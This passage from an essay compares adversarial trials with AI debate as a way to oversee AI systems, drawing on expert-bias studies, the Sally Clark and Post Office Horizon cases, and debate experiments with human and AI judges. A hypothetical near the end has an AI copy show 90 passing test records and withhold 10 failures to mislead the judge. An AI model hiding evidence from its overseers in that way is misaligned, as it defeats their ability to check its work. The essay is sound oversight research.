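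A second expert can still be useful. Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett reported in 2021 that a defence expert could neutralise a prosecution expert's claim to have matched a fingerprint. Rebuttals that offered new evidence, such as a second examination that excluded the defendant, were more effective than a general explanation of how examiners make mistakes. Jurors often give fingerprints too much weight, so more doubt may be an improvement. But the experiment tested whether a rebuttal weakens fingerprint evidence, not whether it weakens bad evidence more than good.

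General scepticism can be enough for a criminal defendant, because the prosecution has to prove its case. In AI debate it would be a failure, because a judge who distrusts both sides whenever they disagree ends up with an accuracy near 50 per cent, and training then rewards the honest debater no more than the dishonest one.

### Experts who drift towards the side that hired them

In the laboratory games, the experts knew the truth and some chose to lie, but courtroom experts may mislead without knowing it, through adversarial allegiance, the tendency of experts' opinions to drift towards the side that hired them. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same case files, deceiving some into thinking they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

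The experts scored each offender on two widely used risk instruments. The Static-99R estimates the risk that a man convicted of a sexual offence will commit another. The PCL-R measures psychopathic traits and leaves more to the expert's judgement. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, note that the effect was clearer on the PCL-R, as one would expect if allegiance affects scoring where experts have room to interpret.

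The largest difference between the two sides' scores was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give an offender a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert would about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the sides scored alike. Not every expert was biased, but the Augusta Free Press reported that most opposing pairs differed by more than chance could explain. Daniel Murrie, who led the study, told Pacific Standard in *Bias in the Court* that people talk about hired guns but nobody thinks of themselves as one.

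The researchers assigned the sides at random, so lawyers could not have caused the difference by picking sympathetic experts. In real cases, such selection may add to it. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whether they would accept work in death penalty cases. Most of them, 140, would work for either side or the court. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 140 did. None would work for the prosecution but not the defence.

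Two experts can also agree on a score and still give the jury opposite impressions. *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, a survey of evaluators, found that those working for the defence preferred to quote reoffending rates over five years and for ordinary groups of offenders, and to stress the uncertainty, while those working for the prosecution preferred rates over ten years and for high-risk groups. Each figure may be accurate. A juror who hears only the two percentages may think the experts disagree about the man, when they have compared him with different groups.

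Allegiance to the hiring side does not appear in every study. Otzipka and Volbert gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child sexual abuse case, and told each one that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had hired them. All three groups rated the allegation about equally credible, but those working for the defence gave more emphasis to evidence against it than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer. Half the participants had to compare the rival explanations in a table, a technique from intelligence analysis, but this made no significant difference. The sample was smaller than Otzipka and Volbert had planned, so they could have missed modest effects.

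Experts may also be more likely to favour the side that hired them when the evidence is poor. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises a 2016 experiment by McAuliff and Jeana Arter on interviews with children. This bias seemed more likely when the evidence was weak or ambiguous, which is when a lay judge most needs a neutral opinion.

Knowing that experts tend to favor the side that hired them does not tell a judge which expert to believe. If both experts lean toward their own sides by the same amount, a judge who needs a number can take the midpoint, but this doesn't help a judge who has to choose between two answers. A judge may also suspect an expert who isn't biased. *A scientist's take on scientific evidence in the courtroom* attributes both the bias and the suspicion to experts being hired by one side.

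### Would a professional judge do better?

American judges decide whether an expert may testify, so they need some grasp of science themselves. From 1923, the leading test was whether the expert's method had gained general acceptance in its field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to consider whether the theory can be and has been tested, what the method's known error rate is, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and whether they generally accept it.

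Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state trial judges about these criteria in *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001). Most judges agreed that they should screen scientific evidence. But only 5 per cent showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to being proved wrong, and only 4 per cent of error rates. They did much better on peer review and general acceptance, which a judge can apply by finding out what other experts think, as with Goldman's second and third cues. Applying falsifiability and error rates requires a judge to assess the science directly.

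The survey asked judges to explain the criteria, and someone who can't explain falsifiability well may still be able to spot a bad study. But in 2000, Kovera and McAuliff sent 144 Florida judges descriptions of a psychological study, some of which described research with a serious flaw. The flaws made no reliable difference to whether the judges would let the jury hear about the study.

Another way to compare judges and juries is to measure how often they agree. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges in 3,576 criminal trials how they would have decided without the jury.

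| | Jury acquitted | Jury convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Judge would have acquitted | 14% | 3% |
| Judge would have convicted | 19% | 64% |

(They counted each hung jury as half an acquittal and half a conviction.)

Judge and jury agreed in 78 per cent of cases. People often cite this figure to show that juries are competent, but it says more about consistency than about accuracy. In the other 22 per cent, either the judge or the jury was wrong about the facts. Their average accuracy can't therefore be higher than

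(100 + 78) / 2 = 89 per cent,

and it reaches 89 per cent only if they were never both wrong. If both were wrong in 20 of every 100 trials, they would still agree 78 per cent of the time, but their average accuracy would be 69 per cent.

Suppose instead that judge and jury are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently. If each is right with probability *p*, they agree with probability

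*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Setting this to 0.78 gives a *p* of about 87 per cent. In 2007 the statistician Bruce Spencer applied similar reasoning to newer trials and estimated that juries were right in at most 87 per cent of them. He thought this figure was probably too high, because judge and jury hear the same witnesses and tend to make the same mistakes.

Some of the disagreement between judges and juries has nothing to do with competence. Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2005 with more than 300 trials and found about the same rate of agreement. Judges seemed to need less proof than juries to convict, and complicated evidence did not explain the disagreements. The finding about complicated evidence is reassuring about juries only if judges understand such evidence well, and the surveys suggest that many don't.

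### Sally Clark

Sally Clark was an English solicitor whose first son, Christopher, died suddenly in 1996, aged 11 weeks. Her second son, Harry, died in 1998, aged 8 weeks. The prosecution argued that she had killed both. Its medical witnesses pointed to possible injuries, which defence experts disputed.

The most memorable evidence was a number. Sir Roy Meadow, a well-known paediatrician, told the jury that the chance of a cot death in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543. The figure came from a large study of infant deaths, and applied to families where nobody smoked, somebody had a job and the mother was over 26. For two deaths, he multiplied the figure by itself:

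1/8,543 × 1/8,543 ≈ 1 in 73 million.

This is correct only if one death has no bearing on the risk of another. The right calculation multiplies the chance of a first death by the chance of a second *given the first*. Brothers share genes, a home and parents, so whatever made the first baby vulnerable may affect the second. If a first cot death made a second ten times as likely, the result would be

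1/8,543 × 1/854 ≈ 1 in 7.3 million.

That still sounds like proof of guilt because of a second, less obvious mistake, which is to treat the figure as the chance that the accused was innocent, as in Lucia de Berk's case. The jury needed to compare the figure with the chance that a mother would murder two babies, which is also very small. The mathematician Ray Hill later estimated that double cot deaths outnumber double infant murders by about nine to one. On that estimate, before considering the medical evidence, the chance that the deaths were natural was about 90 per cent.

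Meadow's choice of families also biased the comparison towards guilt. A home with a wage earner, no smokers and an older mother has a lower risk of cot death, but probably a lower risk of murder too. He used those facts to reduce only the risk of cot death.

A pathologist for the defence, who had helped edit the study that the figure came from, told the jury that squaring it was an oversimplification. The judge warned the jurors that courts do not convict people on statistics. They convicted Clark in 1999 by ten votes to two. Nobody knows how much the number influenced them, but they had heard a vivid figure from one expert and only a reason to doubt it from the other. No statistician testified to explain what they should compare the number with.

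Professional judges did no better at first. In 2000 the Court of Appeal accepted that the figure had problems but upheld the conviction because it thought the rest of the evidence was strong enough. The following year the Royal Statistical Society publicly protested that the calculation had no statistical basis.

Clark won a second appeal in 2003, after more than three years in prison, mainly because a prosecution pathologist had not disclosed laboratory tests. The tests showed bacteria in Harry's body, which pointed to a possible natural cause of death. The judges added that the misleading statistics would probably have been enough on their own to overturn the verdict.

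## What happens when one side has more money, skill or information?

The outcome of a contest between advocates depends on each side's money, the skill of its lawyers and the evidence it can get. Two sides that look evenly matched in the courtroom can still differ in any of these. Sally Clark had her own experienced lawyers and experts, but the laboratory tests that eventually freed her had stayed in a prosecution pathologist's files.

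### Repeat players and one-shotters

The American legal scholar Marc Galanter gave the best-known account of such differences in a 1974 essay, *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*. Galanter, in *Afterword*, a follow-up, proposed studying litigation by looking first at the parties instead of the rules or the courts. "One-shotters" go to court rarely, like a tenant facing eviction. "Repeat players" fight many similar cases, like a company that evicts fifty tenants a year. The 1974 essay lists the advantages of repeat players:

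- They know what decided earlier cases, so they can write contracts and keep records with the next one in mind.
- They have specialists available, and each new case costs them less to start.
- They get to know court staff and other officials.
- They have a reputation to protect, which makes their threats to fight believable.
- They can play the odds, accepting a heavy loss in one case for a better total over many.
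- They can lobby for rules that suit them.
- They can settle cases that might set a bad precedent and fight those likely to set a good one.
- They can tell which rules will make a difference in practice, and spend money on getting those enforced.

A litigant who can choose which cases set precedents can distort the law even if every judge is fair. Suppose 100 customers each claim £10,000 from an insurer under the same unclear clause. If the customer with the strongest case won, the ruling would cost the insurer £1 million across all the claims. The insurer can offer that customer £20,000 to settle, and go to court against someone with a weaker case. The customer has good reason to accept, but the other 99 then lose their best chance of a favourable ruling.

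Being a repeat player is different from being rich. A millionaire getting divorced may be a one-shotter, and Galanter recognised that people often arrested for drunkenness gain none of these advantages from their many court appearances.

Later research broadly fits Galanter's theory. *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* reviews this research and reports that governments have generally won more often than businesses, and businesses more often than individuals. But governments may also win more because they choose stronger cases. *A Classic at 25* calls Galanter's essay partly a "period piece", because success in court explains little of why powerful people do well in society. This criticism concerns how much the theory explains outside the courts and doesn't challenge its list of advantages in court.

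### Assigning lawyers by lot

Comparing the clients of good and bad lawyers doesn't show what the lawyers contributed, because the clients' cases may differ too. The way Philadelphia assigns lawyers to murder defendants who can't afford one allows a fairer comparison. Since 1993, the city has sent every fifth such case to its public defender office, and courts have appointed private lawyers for the other four. A case's place in the queue doesn't depend on its strength, so the two groups of defendants should be similar on average.

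Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, used this rule to measure the effect of having a public defender. Their main data covered 3,412 defendants charged with murder between 1994 and 2005.

| Outcome | Effect of a public defender, compared with an appointed lawyer |
|---|---|
| Conviction for murder | 19% lower |
| Life sentence | 62% lower |
| Expected time in prison | 24% lower |

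These are relative changes. If appointed lawyers' clients were convicted of murder in 70 of every 100 cases, public defenders' clients would be convicted in about 57. The number of charges on which defendants were found guilty did not differ between the groups, so public defenders' clients may often have been convicted of a less serious crime rather than acquitted.

Anderson and Heaton attribute the difference to pay, conflicts of interest and isolation. Appointed lawyers earned low fees that made careful preparation unprofitable, depended on judges for future work, and mostly worked alone. Public defenders had salaries, colleagues and investigators. The study can't separate the effect of greater skill from the effect of more time and money.

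Anderson and Heaton found much smaller effects with the methods of earlier, non-random studies than with random assignment, according to *Measuring the Effect of Defense Counsel on Homicide Case Outcomes*, another report on the same research. Studies that simply compare one lawyer's clients with another's may therefore miss much of the effect lawyers have.

In *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance*, Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2013) used a lottery to decide which tenants facing eviction in a Massachusetts district court would be offered full legal representation. Almost all the tenants had first received some help from a legal aid lawyer, mainly with written answers and requests for evidence. About two-thirds of the tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with one-third of the others. In cases that were mainly about money, tenants with an offer came out ahead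 by an average of 9.4 months' rent, compared with 1.9 months for the rest.

The same researchers found no such benefit in a second experiment, in a specialised housing court. *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) compared an offer of full representation with a referral to a scheme that provided a lawyer for the day. It found no statistically significant effect on who kept the home or how much money changed hands.

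Neither experiment was large. The district court study covered 129 cases, so its difference of 33 percentage points has a margin of error of about 16 points either way. The housing court study covered 184 cases, and if half of those tenants kept their homes, a true effect of up to about 14 points could have gone undetected by chance. The housing court study therefore rules out a benefit as large as the one found in the district court study, but not a modest one.

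Several differences between the courts could explain the results. According to J-PAL's *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States*, a housing specialist led mediation sessions forcefully in the housing court, and the judge encouraged the parties to settle, which may have left the lawyers with less influence. If so, an active neutral official can make the result depend less on who has the better advocate. But Greiner and colleagues also describe the district court lawyers as "aggressive, confrontational, scary" and the housing court lawyers as deal-brokers. The district court programme also sought out and screened its clients, while housing court tenants had to ask for help. With only two courts to compare, nobody can tell which difference was responsible.

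### What a changed verdict shows about the truth

None of these researchers knew which defendants had committed murder or which tenants had a legal right to stay. A better lawyer may help an innocent client or a guilty one avoid punishment, and both outcomes count as the same effect in the data.

The results do show that some verdicts were wrong. Because the assignment was close to random, roughly the same share of defendants, *g*, should have been convicted of murder in each group. If a court convicts a share *c*, then at least |*c* − *g*| of its verdicts must be mistakes. For two groups with conviction rates *c*₁ and *c*₂,

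error₁ + error₂ ≥ |*c*₁ − *g*| + |*c*₂ − *g*| ≥ |*c*₁ − *c*₂|.

The conviction rate was 70 per cent for the appointed lawyers' clients and 57 per cent for the public defenders' clients, so the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 13 percentage points, whatever share of the defendants were murderers. But the mistakes could all be in one group. If 57 per cent of the defendants were murderers, the public defenders' clients might all have received the right verdict. If 70 per cent were, the same might be true of the appointed lawyers' clients.

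Estimates of wrongful convictions give a rough idea of which is more likely. Gross and colleagues estimate that about 4 per cent of people sentenced to death are innocent. If that rate applied here, about 3 of the 70 convicted clients would be innocent, and preventing all of their convictions would explain only 3 of the 13 missing murder convictions. The other 10 would involve murderers who escaped a murder conviction, or people whose killings were legally a lesser crime. Exonerations rarely reveal that someone convicted of murder was guilty only of a lesser crime, so the calculation can't settle whether the public defenders made verdicts more accurate.

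The same bound is harder to apply to evictions, because many end in a settlement. A landlord may agree to let a tenant stay even when neither of them is right about the law. The Philadelphia result still suggests a risk in training AI through debate. If changing the advocate changes the verdict on the same question, some of the reward goes to the wrong answer.

### Horizon and the missing money

The state owns the British Post Office, but self-employed sub-postmasters run most of its branches. In 1999 the Post Office began to install Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. Staff entered each sale, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If staff counted less than that, the Post Office usually demanded that the sub-postmaster pay the shortfall.

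Some shortfalls existed only in the software. In 2015, for example, a branch received £8,000 in cash, but Horizon recorded the delivery four times. Its records therefore showed £32,000, and the branch seemed to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu staff could also change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing, though the Post Office denied this for years.

According to the BBC, more than 900 sub-postmasters were wrongly accused. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself, so it was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. It also controlled much of the evidence about whether a crime had happened.

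An expert for the later public inquiry analysed some 57,000 technical records and highlighted an early fault in what the supplier called "accounting integrity". A transcript from the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024) shows that the fault was one of the last problems from the acceptance process to be closed, and that the supplier was still discussing its status in January 2000.

The law changed in the Post Office's favour at about the same time. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone relying on computer evidence in a criminal case had to show that the computer had worked properly, or that any fault had not affected its output. Parliament repealed this rule in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, as Baroness Chakrabarti explains in Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Courts then presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there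 was evidence that it wasn't.

A defendant could still challenge the presumption. Mason, in *The presumption that computers are reliable*, says that in principle this takes little evidence, and the prosecution must then prove that the computer was reliable. But the evidence a sub-postmaster needed was in records that the Post Office and Fujitsu held.

### Why sub-postmasters lost one at a time

Lee Castleton ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, England. Horizon showed shortfalls of about £26,000, and he phoned the helpline repeatedly to report problems. The Post Office sued him, and he represented himself at the trial because he couldn't afford a lawyer. In 2007 a High Court judge concluded that Horizon had been working properly and ordered him to repay the money. He also had to pay the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000, which bankrupted him.

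Spending £321,000 to recover £26,000 makes no sense for a party that expects to fight only one case, but it can for a repeat player. Castleton could gain nothing beyond his own case. The Post Office, however, would come out ahead even without recovering its costs if his defeat persuaded another 12 sub-postmasters to pay similar sums without a fight.

Seema Misra, accused of stealing about £74,000 from her branch in Surrey, had a barrister and her own computer expert, Charles McLachlan. The Post Office relied on Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who had helped build Horizon. McLachlan did not have full access to the system's records, so he could suggest how Horizon might have gone wrong but could not show that it had. A jury convicted Misra in 2010, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

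Neither the jury nor McLachlan knew about a memo from the same year on a bug that corrupted some branches' accounts. It warned that if the bug became widely known, it could cause a "loss of confidence in the Horizon system".

English law requires an expert witness to help the court, even against the side that is paying, and to disclose facts that weaken the expert's own opinion. Jenkins told the inquiry in 2024 that he had not known an expert's duties until 2020. Post Office Scandal's *Gareth Jenkins Day 2* reports that the inquiry's barrister then showed he had been sent an explanation of them in 2006. In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned it that Jenkins had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of, and advised it to stop using him as a witness. The people already convicted did not learn of this advice until 2020.

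Many cases were never contested in court. Jo Hamilton pleaded guilty to false accounting over a £36,000 shortfall so that the Post Office would drop a theft charge, and she had to agree not to blame Horizon. Sub-postmasters also had trouble seeing that their cases were connected. A single unexplained shortfall could be due to theft, carelessness or a software fault. Hundreds of similar complaints make a software fault much more likely, but only the Post Office and Fujitsu could see them all. Many callers to the helpline remember staff telling them that nobody else was having problems.

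In Shin's model, a judge should count silence against the party likely to have the evidence. A court following this rule would have asked why the Post Office had not produced complete error records. The presumption instead encouraged courts to treat missing evidence of a fault as a reason to trust the computer.

### The group action

In 2009 Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster, and others formed the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance. It took them years to find the money for a case. A litigation funder then agreed to pay the costs in return for a share of any winnings, and 555 people sued the Post Office together.

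The money paid for barristers and an IT expert who could work out which records to demand. The most important record was the Known Error Log, in which Fujitsu staff described faults and how to deal with them. The Post Office resisted handing it over and questioned its relevance. After losing an early judgment in March 2019, the Post Office tried and failed to have the judge removed.

Once experts for both sides could search the records, their disagreement narrowed. They agreed there was strong evidence that between 12 and 29 separate bugs had caused lasting errors in branch accounts. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat" and ruled that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust".

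This result supports the defenders of adversarial procedure in one respect, because two opposing teams with enough money, competent experts and the same records established the truth about a very complicated system. It also resembles the result of the experiment by Block and colleagues, in which adversarial procedure did better when the honest side had a clue to what its opponent was hiding. But the sub-postmasters needed about twenty years, a commercial investor and hundreds of fellow claimants to get the money, experts and records.

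Winning was also expensive. Lord Beamish, who campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the House of Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money defending itself (Hansard). The Post Office settled the group action for £57.75 million, but lawyers and funders took most of this, leaving the claimants about £12 million, or a little over £20,000 each. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes later compensation schemes as slow and adversarial too.

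### The inquiry and the presumption since 2019

The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament passed a law in 2024 that quashed hundreds more. A public inquiry chaired by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, has investigated who knew what. It works more like a continental investigation than an English trial, because the chair decides what to investigate and the inquiry's own barristers ask most of the questions.

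The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, covers human impact and compensation. The inquiry found that even the second version of Horizon, introduced in 2010, sometimes produced illusory gains and losses, and that some staff at both Fujitsu and the Post Office knew this. In its response, *We apologise unreservedly*, the Post Office said that 9,100 people had received more than £1.2 billion in total.

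As of mid-2026, the rest of the report was not expected before September because people facing criticism have a right to reply first, as Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026) explains. At the end of November 2026, the police were focusing on 15 suspects, according to headlines collected in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

Reform of the presumption has also been slow. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence in January 2025 in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69, then withdrew the proposal. In March she proposed a different rule, under which a court would accept computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was satisfied it was reliable. She withdrew that as well, because peers expected the government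 to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases. According to Hansard, Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner, complained that this would keep the "absurdity" of presuming computers reliable.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect in October 2026, deals largely with other subjects, but it adds a note relevant to private prosecutors, such as the Post Office once was. The note points out that a court may have to refuse to issue a summons if the prosecutor has not disclosed everything material to that decision.

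Changing the presumption alone might not have saved the sub-postmasters. Under section 69, courts accepted assurances from people familiar with a computer, so a statement from a Fujitsu employee might have been enough. Some lawyers argue that proper disclosure would have prevented the wrongful convictions under the existing law. Requiring proof for every computer record would also burden courts, since nearly all modern evidence passes through a computer. But other countries manage with stricter rules. According to Hansard, Arbuthnot cited a letter from the minister when he told the Lords that German systems must meet formal test protocols before courts rely on their output, and that digital evidence in French courts must be shown to be reliable and unaltered.

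The same argument has started again over Capture, an accounting program that some branches used before Horizon. Beamish said that when he first raised Capture, the Post Office had no information on it, so campaigners had to reconstruct how it worked. By March 2026 the Post Office was nonetheless opposing the first Capture appeal.

### Money, skill and access to evidence

Three separate disadvantages contributed to these defeats.

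| Disadvantage | Example from the Horizon cases | What reduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Castleton faced an opponent that ran up £321,000 in costs | A litigation funder |
| Skill | He had to question technical witnesses himself | Specialist barristers and an IT expert |
| Access to evidence | The Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records | Disclosure ordered or agreed in the group action |

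Money, skill and information are easy to confuse, since money can buy skill and skilled lawyers know which documents to ask for. Misra's trial helps to separate them, because she had a barrister and a qualified expert who still could not show what had gone wrong without the records. Castleton had no lawyer, and even with the records he could hardly have found the relevant faults among tens of thousands of technical entries.

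In AI debate, using copies of one model on both sides removes most of the gap in skill because both have the same training, although the model may still defend some kinds of answer better than others. Self-play also makes both debaters repeat players. Each has argued before the same kind of judge many times, so neither gains an advantage from this experience, though both may learn the judge's weaknesses.

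The equivalent of money in AI debate is computing time, searches and words, and two copies of the same model can have unequal amounts of these. Allowing one copy nine searches and its opponent one could produce the same imbalance as the nine-against-one appraisals. Developers can prevent this by giving both copies the same amounts, which is far easier than giving every defendant in Philadelphia the same resources.

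Access to evidence depends on what a debater is allowed to see, not on how capable it is. According to Hansard, Baroness Kidron asked the House of Lords how someone harmed by a computer error could make their case "without having proper access to the system from which the evidence emerged". The same question applies to an AI debater that can't examine the source of the evidence.

Suppose an AI system has written a program and says it is safe. It has the complete test records, and a second copy must argue that the program is faulty without seeing them. The first copy can show the judge genuine records of 90 successful tests and leave out 10 failures. Checking that the quotations are authentic won't help, because every one of them is. The second copy can only say that software often contains faults, which it could say equally well about a perfect program. If *A* is that argument, the judge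 should multiply the odds that the program is faulty by

P(*A* if faulty) / P(*A* if sound) = 1/1 = 1,

which leaves the judge's opinion exactly where it was. McLachlan was in much the same position at Misra's trial. A record of one of the failures would be far more likely to exist if the program was faulty, so it could change the judge's mind at once, but only the first copy can produce it.

The imbalance does less harm when the side with the records is telling the truth, since it will want to show them, or when the judge knows what records exist and treats a refusal to share them as evidence against that side. But the referees Block and Parker studied did not reliably draw such conclusions from silence, and the judge in Castleton's case had no list of the missing records.

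## Do AI debates show the strengths and failures of trials?

Researchers who test AI debate usually know the right answer to each question, so they can count how often the judge finds it. Nobody can do this for real trials. Most experiments also give both debaters the same material, which removes the disadvantage that defeated the sub-postmasters.

Early experiments measured whether a judge picked the right answer after a single debate. Some newer ones train AI systems on the judge's verdicts and measure what the systems learn to do. A debate format can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

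### Human debaters and a hidden story

In the 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, people played the part of the AI systems. Twelve of the 19 participants came from New York University's debate team. The judges, who had not read the story being discussed, were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent of the time after a consultancy, which had one expert instead of two. Debates were also about a third shorter than consultancies.

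The judges' mistakes had different causes in the two formats. In 46 per cent of the debates that misled the judge, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52 per cent of the consultancies that did so, the expert had obscured the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues therefore expect more skilled experts to make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate.

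The missed arguments resemble the wrongful convictions in which defence lawyers did not challenge invalid forensic testimony. But in a third of the debates that went wrong, the judge ended the debate after one round, or immediately after switching answers, so neither debater could correct the judge's final reasoning. Two advocates did not always keep these judges from deciding too early, contrary to Fuller's hope.

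When the AI model GPT-4 took the experts' place, debate did no better than consultancy. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, for every role, with weaker models as judges. Across nine sets of questions, judges did better with debate than with consultancy.

Consultancy is easy to beat, though, because the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with a judge answering alone, and found that debate clearly helped only when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. On mathematics, logic and science questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, the benefit was small or absent.

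The early success of debate therefore fits Milgrom and Roberts's model, in which an opponent produces the decisive document and the judge only has to recognise it. It is weaker evidence on whether a judge can follow an argument too hard to work out alone. Boudreau and McCubbins found a similar limit when reading two experts' reasons helped people with easy maths problems but not with difficult ones.

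Kenton and colleagues also ran a version in which the AI system chose its own answer. When the AI argued alone, it convinced the judge as often when its answer was wrong as when it was right. When it faced an opponent, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

### Judges who start with an opinion

In the Carolina experiment of 1972, a second presenter made biased judges less likely to convict, but Damaška objected that the case had no correct verdict. Two experiments with AI debaters have tested biased judges on questions with known answers.

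Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views. Each person judged several factual claims about the disease before and after hearing from AI advisers. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. After consultancy, it fell slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent.

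A lone consultant did the most harm to judges who started with the right answer. When the consultant argued for a wrong answer, these judges switched to it about half the time. Among judges with mainstream views, 22.9 per cent of consultancies turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 8.6 per cent of debates. Sceptical judges also did better with debate than with consultancy, but the 4.7-point difference was not statistically significant.

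These results support the Carolina finding and partly answer Damaška. But the comparison is different, because the single presenter in 1972 read out both sides' facts, while a consultant argues for only one.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on less familiar subjects, such as supersonic airliners and the 3D printing of human organs. About half began with a correct general belief about their subject and half with a false one. Some chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Others questioned a single consultant, and some worked in groups.

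| How people judged | Right before | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, after a consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Alone, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| After a debate and a group discussion | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| By majority vote after a debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| By a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate alone and from both kinds of voting were statistically significant. The 16-point gain for people judging alone probably overstates what they learned, because they started out less accurate than a coin toss. If some of them had just guessed again, the group's accuracy would have risen towards 50 per cent. The percentages also come from only 92 people, so the final figure of 57.6 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

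Combining these people with those who later discussed the debate in groups gives better evidence. Together they were right 61.3 per cent of the time straight after reading the debate. Those who said they were at least 75 per cent confident were right 74 per cent of the time, which explains why giving confident people more weight in a vote helped.

The votes reused the answers of the same people, so the useful comparison is between 65.3 per cent for the weighted vote and 61.3 per cent for individuals. If three people are each right with probability *p* and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

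*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*),

which is about 67 per cent when *p* is 61.3 per cent. Even with full independence, then, a small panel would add only a few points. Spencer's warning about judges and juries applies here too, because people who read the same debate tend to make the same mistakes. Discussion added nothing. The people in the discussion groups had been right 63.0 per cent of the time before they talked.

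### Weaker AI judges

AI models would probably have to judge most of the debates used in training, but Carro and colleagues found that debate helped AI judges less reliably than human ones. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although this drop was not quite statistically significant, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. They suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks, and these models probably knew many of the facts already.

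Panels of AI judges made up of three copies of one model had a further problem. A judge who alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8 per cent of the time, compared with only 17.7 per cent for a judge who alone held the wrong answer. The pattern reversed in panels of different models with different assigned personalities. Goldman's point about experts also applies to judges, since agreement among copies is weak evidence that any of them is right.

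In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated when debate helps an AI judge. One model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended it. A critic, usually a second copy of the same model, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

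Adding the critic raised that score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. On the programming problems, a second defender of the proposed answer did not help as much as a critic, so the benefit didn't come only from hearing more argument.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's points instead of summarising them. In one failed pairing, the researchers reviewed a sample of the judge's correct verdicts. The judge had done its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of them when it heard only the proposer, but in 16 to 31 per cent when it also heard a critic. The American judges Gatowski surveyed had a similar weakness when they had to assess a scientific method themselves.

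The three successful pairings contradict Levett and Kovera's finding about jurors, who became more sceptical of sound and flawed research alike after hearing an opposing expert. With a critic, the AI judges' acceptance rate for wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 points, while they rejected about as many right answers as before. The critic could often give a specific reason that a capable judge could test, such as an input that made a program fail.

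A later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), adds mathematics problems and concludes that debate helps only if the judge is above a certain level of ability. Irving and colleagues had suspected in 2018 that such a threshold might exist. The five pairings are too few to show where the threshold is, and a judge's general ability is hard to separate from its willingness to check.

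### Judges swayed by presentation

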